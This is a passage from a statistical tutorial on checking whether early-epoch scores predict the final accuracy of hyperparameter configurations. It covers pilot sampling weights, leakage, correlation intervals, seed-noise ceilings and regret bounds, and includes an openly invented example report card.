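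In the imagined pilot, the team sorts the 200 configurations into five bands of 40. It draws 16 from the top band, where the finalists will come from, and six from each of the others, which may contain slow starters. This sample has too many high scorers for its overall correlation to represent the full set of 200. To estimate the correlation for the full set, the team can weight each top-band run by 40/16 = 2.5 and every other run by 40/6 ≈ 6.7.

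The pilot should use the same network as the real searches. Shrestha and colleagues retrained two networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 with each of 43 augmentation programs. The two networks' final accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.855, so a program that worked well for one usually worked well for the other. But the correlation between one-epoch scores and final accuracy was 0.47 for MobileNetV2 and −0.02 for ResNet. A pilot on MobileNetV2 would have made the score look more useful than it was for ResNet.

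### How a validation can flatter the predictor

Taking the early score and the final result from the same run usually raises their correlation. Using the same run is appropriate if the team will continue the best runs, but misleading if it will retrain the winning configuration with a new seed. To check for this, the team can take the early score from one run and the final result from another run of the same configuration with a different seed. Comparing that correlation with the single-run correlation shows how much of the agreement came from shared luck.

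Very poor runs can also inflate the correlation. Machine translation researchers found this problem when comparing automatic quality scores with human judgements. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020), the correlation for BLEU, a widely used score, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on English–Kazakh without outlying systems. Removing outliers raised most correlations for one other language pair, so a report should give the correlation with and without outliers. The team should also define failure in advance. Naik and colleagues set their accuracy thresholds before generating any data, so they could not move a threshold to improve the results.

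Testing only candidates that the early score has already selected has two opposite effects. It lowers the correlation, because the scores vary less. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the early scores to a fraction u of its original size, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.55. But selection also makes regret look smaller, because a strong candidate that the score rejected never gets a full run, so its final performance stays unknown. Sampling candidates from every band for full runs fixes both problems.

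Later information can leak into an early score unnoticed. A program might smooth a loss curve using points from the second epoch, or scale each reading by the run's final loss. Naik and colleagues left the number of inactive units in a network out of their one-epoch predictor because they measured it at the end of epoch two. They also excluded runs that had already failed from each failure forecast, since flagging those would have added easy successes. A simple check is to delete everything recorded after the prediction point from a copy of the logs, then calculate the score from that copy.

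Trying many predictors on the same finished runs brings back the winner's curse. A team might compare training loss with validation accuracy, and try several smoothing windows and stopping points. If it tries 20 independent scores on a 40-run pilot and all are useless, the best will still have a rank correlation of about 0.3 on average. To avoid this, the team can choose the score on some configurations and test it once on others, as Naik and colleagues did with their reserved 20%. A 40-run pilot is too small to split this way, so the team should either fix the score in advance or confirm the winner on a fresh batch of runs. The final results should also come from images that weren't used for the early scores.

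The reserved configurations can still be too similar to the ones used for fitting. Naik and colleagues found that their run identifiers repeated across two sampling phases, so they looked for duplicates by comparing hyperparameters. They also used a splitting rule that would keep all runs of a configuration on the same side of the split. Neither step removes near-duplicates, such as two configurations with learning rates of 0.010 and 0.011. One check is to forecast each reserved run by copying the result of the most similar configuration in the fitting data. If this does almost as well as the predictor, the early measurements add little. A stricter check is to reserve a whole region of hyperparameter values, such as every configuration with a learning rate above 0.1.

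### How precise the correlation is

A correlation from a few dozen runs is a rough estimate. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty is to convert it to the Fisher z scale, on which the error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of runs. For the MobileNetV2 result, ρ = 0.47 and n = 43, so z = 0.51 and the standard error is 1/√40 = 0.158. The 95% interval for z is 0.51 ± 1.96 × 0.158, or 0.20 to 0.82. Converting both ends back gives a correlation between 0.20 and 0.68, so the true relationship could be anywhere from nearly useless to fairly strong.

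Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 on the z scale requires 1.96/√(n − 3) ≤ 0.1, which gives n = 388. The table shows the 95% interval for two observed correlations:

| Runs | Observed 0.47 | Observed 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.23 to 0.85 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.03 to 0.76 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 43 | 0.20 to 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.30 to 0.61 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 388 | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

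Few teams have the resources for 388 full runs, but a pilot of about 40 is still enough to distinguish a score that predicts final performance well from a useless one. The pilot provides much less information about how well the score works among the best candidates, because only a fraction of the runs fall in that group.

These intervals are slightly too narrow for rank correlations. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses a larger variance for z, (1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3), which would widen the MobileNetV2 interval to between 0.18 and 0.68. Repeatedly splitting the same runs into training and test sets doesn't provide new evidence, because the splits overlap. Naik and colleagues used ten such splits during development and widened their intervals to allow for the overlap.

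### How seed noise limits the correlation

Even a perfect predictor cannot foresee the luck of a particular full run. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true final accuracies, meaning their averages over many seeds. Let e be the standard deviation between seeds and m the number of full runs per candidate. The reliability of the measured results is

R = s² / (s² + e²/m)

A score that matched the true averages exactly would have an expected correlation of about √R with the measured results. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), which predicts the problems a language model will solve more often after reinforcement learning, calls √R the noise ceiling. In its main comparison of independent runs, the ceiling was about 0.89, so R was about 0.79. A predictor with a correlation of 0.6 would explain 36% of the total variance in those results, which is about 45% of the predictable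 variance (0.36/0.89²).

On CIFAR-10, Jordan found a seed standard deviation of 0.15 points after 64 epochs. With that amount of noise, the ceilings are:

| Spread of true accuracies (s), points | One full run each | Three full runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Seed noise hardly matters when the candidates differ widely, but it can hide much of a real relationship among the best ones. To estimate R for single runs, the team can train each candidate with two seeds and correlate the two sets of final results. The team need not make the same correction for noise in the early score, because real searches will have that noise too.

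Jordan's results also suggest that a larger test set would reduce the noise in scores after 64 epochs. If a network's errors on different images were independent, the standard deviation at that stage would be 0.145 points, almost the measured 0.149. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points above average on the other half. Most of the noise therefore came from the limited number of test images. After only a few epochs, most of the noise comes from real differences between the networks, so early scores still need more seeds.

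The amount of noise depends heavily on the measure. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, concluded that the seed alone could explain a half-point difference in CIFAR-10 accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that no small change to the input would alter the network's answer, and reported a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds. A team using such a measure cannot rely on a noise estimate for ordinary accuracy.

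### What a correlation guarantees about regret

An early score can correlate strongly with final accuracy and still lead to a very bad choice of configuration. Suppose that 50 of 100 configurations finish at 90% accuracy and 50 at 10%. Every good configuration has an early score of 90 and every bad one has a score of 10, except for one bad configuration that scores just above 90. The Pearson correlation between early score and final accuracy is 0.98, but the configuration with the highest early score finishes 80 percentage points below the best.

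Viola worked out how far this can go. The analysis covers K candidates with real results and predicted scores on one or more tasks, and a Pearson correlation calculated over the whole table. Viola defines the guarantee as the largest regret that any set of scores with the reported correlation could cause. When choosing a candidate separately for each task, the correlation guarantees nothing unless

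1 − r² < 2.92 / K (approximately)

A simpler version of the proof shows where K comes from. It uses T tasks, with all results on a scale from 0 to 1. After the best straight-line rescaling of the scores, the squared differences between scores and results add up to S(1 − r²), where S is the sum of the results' squared deviations from their mean. This total limits how large the errors can be.

Now suppose that the score ties the best candidate on a task with one whose result is lower by g. The least costly way to do this is to give both a score halfway between their results, which uses 2 × (g/2)² = g²/2 of the budget. Doing it on every task uses Tg²/2. Because the results lie between 0 and 1, S is at most KT/4, so

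g ≤ √(K(1 − r²) / 2)

More candidates mean a larger budget, while a mistake at the top still uses the same amount. Once 1 − r² reaches 2/K, this bound allows a loss of the whole scale. Viola's full proof takes account of the other candidates' results and finds the exact threshold, which is just below 2.92/K:

| Candidates | Correlation needed to guarantee anything |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 0.707 |
| 10 | above 0.854 |
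| 25 | above 0.942 |
| 40 | above 0.964 |
| 200 | above 0.993 |

Passing the threshold rules out only the largest possible loss. With five candidates, guaranteeing that the loss is at most five points requires a correlation of about 0.9995.

Choosing one overall winner is a different decision, because it depends on each candidate's average across tasks. In this made-up example, the early score orders both benchmarks correctly but picks the wrong overall winner:

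| Candidate | Benchmark 1: early, final | Benchmark 2: early, final | Average: early, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 70 | 25, 50 | 37.5, 60.0 |
| B | 30, 60 | 30, 65 | 30.0, 62.5 |

The score exaggerates A's lead on the first benchmark, so A has the best average score and the team loses 2.5 points by choosing it. Viola proves that if a measure uses only the order of candidates within each task, its value alone cannot guarantee a good overall winner. A validation for choosing an overall winner should therefore report the candidates' average scores and results. With a single dataset and a single measure, as in the imagined pilot, choosing the winner on each task and choosing the overall winner are the same decision.

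Another useful number is the largest gap in final results between two candidates that the early score ranks in the wrong order. Viola shows that this gap equals the worst regret the score could cause if someone used it to choose from a subset of the tested candidates.

### Viola's audits

Viola applied the bounds to DataDecide, treating its 25 corpora as the candidates, its ten benchmarks as the tasks, and the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models as the real results. Each of the 13 smaller model sizes served as a predictor. For ten of the 13, the correlation was too low to guarantee anything. The 530-million-parameter models reached a correlation of 0.977, above the threshold for 25 candidates. But when Viola calculated the guarantee for DataDecide's actual results, a predictor with that correlation could still have picked the worst corpus on every benchmark, losing an average of 12.1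 points.

Pairwise accuracy had a similar weakness for choosing one corpus overall. Moving the worst of the 25 corpora to the top of a correct ranking reverses only 24 of the 300 pairs. The ranking is still 92% correct, higher than the accuracy at any model size (at most 89%), but the chosen corpus is 7.6 points below the best. With K candidates, the same mistake reverses 2/K of the pairs, so a ranking of 200 candidates could be 99% correct and still put the worst one first.

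These are worst cases, and actual losses can be much smaller. In the DataDecide audit, the corpus that actually ranked first was within one point of the best for four of the 13 sizes. Viola also tested 13 scores for untrained networks on the 15,625 designs in NAS-Bench-201. Their correlations were consistent with an average loss of 67 points per dataset, but the actual loss was 2.0 points for the best score and 5.4 for the median one.

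Random errors rarely fall where they would do the most damage. In simulations on nine tables of real results, halving the size of the errors lowered the maximum regret guaranteed by the correlation by a factor of 1.75 on average, but lowered the expected regret by a factor of 3.2. The guarantee therefore overstates expected regret by a larger factor as a predictor improves. It is a reason to measure regret directly rather than an estimate of what a team will lose.

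Limits on regret based on absolute errors can also be too pessimistic. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) proves that regret depends only on the error in the predicted difference between the chosen candidate and the true best. If one-epoch accuracy is between 28 and 31 points too low for every candidate, the early leader can finish at most three points behind the best. Adding the two largest absolute errors would give a limit of 62 points. The same paper proposes checking these differences only among the finalists, using real outcomes that were not used to build the predictor.

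### How many candidates to promote

The number of finalists needed depends on how common good candidates are among the high scorers.

Suppose that four of the 16 top-band configurations in the imagined pilot finish within 0.5 points of the best result in the pilot. If the early score has no ability to rank candidates within that band, each finalist has a chance of about q = 4/16 = 0.25 of being good enough. The chance that at least one of k finalists is good enough is

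P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With only 16 runs, q is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.52. The table therefore includes the chance at the low end:

| Finalists | Epochs for the search | Chance if q = 0.25 | Chance if q = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 25% | 7% |
| 3 | 500 | 58% | 20% |
| 5 | 700 | 76% | 32% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 90% | 45% |
| 12 | 1,400 | 97% | 60% |

Going from three finalists to eight adds 500 epochs and raises the estimated chance by 32 percentage points. Going from eight to 12 adds 400 epochs and raises it by another seven points, or more if q is low. The calculation would overestimate this chance if the highest scorers in the top band tended to finish worse than the others in the band.

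Regret can also be higher in later searches than in the pilot. Viola compared the regret of automatic translation scores in consecutive years of a competition, and the second year's regret was higher in 39 of 55 cases. The systems and types of text changed between years, as candidates and datasets often do between searches. A team can keep checking the predictor with little extra computation by adding one or two randomly chosen low scorers to the finalists in each search.

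### A report card for the imagined pilot

All results in this card are invented, but the intervals and limits follow from the formulas above. The team ran the top-band configurations with two seeds each, which brings the total to 56 full runs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Choose one of 200 configurations for one dataset, accepting a loss of up to 0.5 points |
| Early score | Validation accuracy after the first epoch of a 100-epoch schedule |
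| Final result | Test accuracy after 100 epochs, from new seeds |
| Sample | 16 configurations from the top fifth by early score and six from each other fifth |
| Failures | Eight of 40 finished below the preset limit of 45%; they also had the eight lowest early scores |
| Spearman, all 40 | 0.80 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.89) |
| Spearman, 32 without failures | 0.62 (0.35 to 0.80) |
| Spearman, 16 in the top fifth | 0.21 (−0.32 to 0.64) |
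| Noise ceiling, top fifth | About 0.80 for single runs and 0.88 for two-seed averages |
| Pearson, all 40 | 0.93, too low for any worst-case guarantee |
| Largest gap in a wrongly ordered pair | 5.2 points |
| Regret within the pilot | 1.4 points for the early leader, 0.9 keeping three, 0.2 keeping eight |
| Good candidates missed | None of the 24 runs outside the top fifth finished within 0.5 points of the best |
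| Changes made after seeing final results | None |
| Recommended use | Promote the top eight and train them fully |
| New pilot needed if | The dataset, network, schedule or range of hyperparameters changes |

The low correlation in the top fifth is probably not due to noise in the final results, because the ceiling there is 0.88. But 16 runs are too few to show whether the score can rank good candidates at all. Finding no good candidates among the other 24 runs is also weak evidence, since up to about 12% of the configurations outside the top fifth could still be good enough.

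If the team wants a better score, it can reuse the pilot's final results, which took the most compute to produce. Training the same 40 configurations for five epochs with fresh seeds would take only 200 more epochs, and the team could compare those scores with the final results. If the five-epoch score looks better, it still needs a test on new configurations, because the team will have chosen it after seeing the pilot's results.
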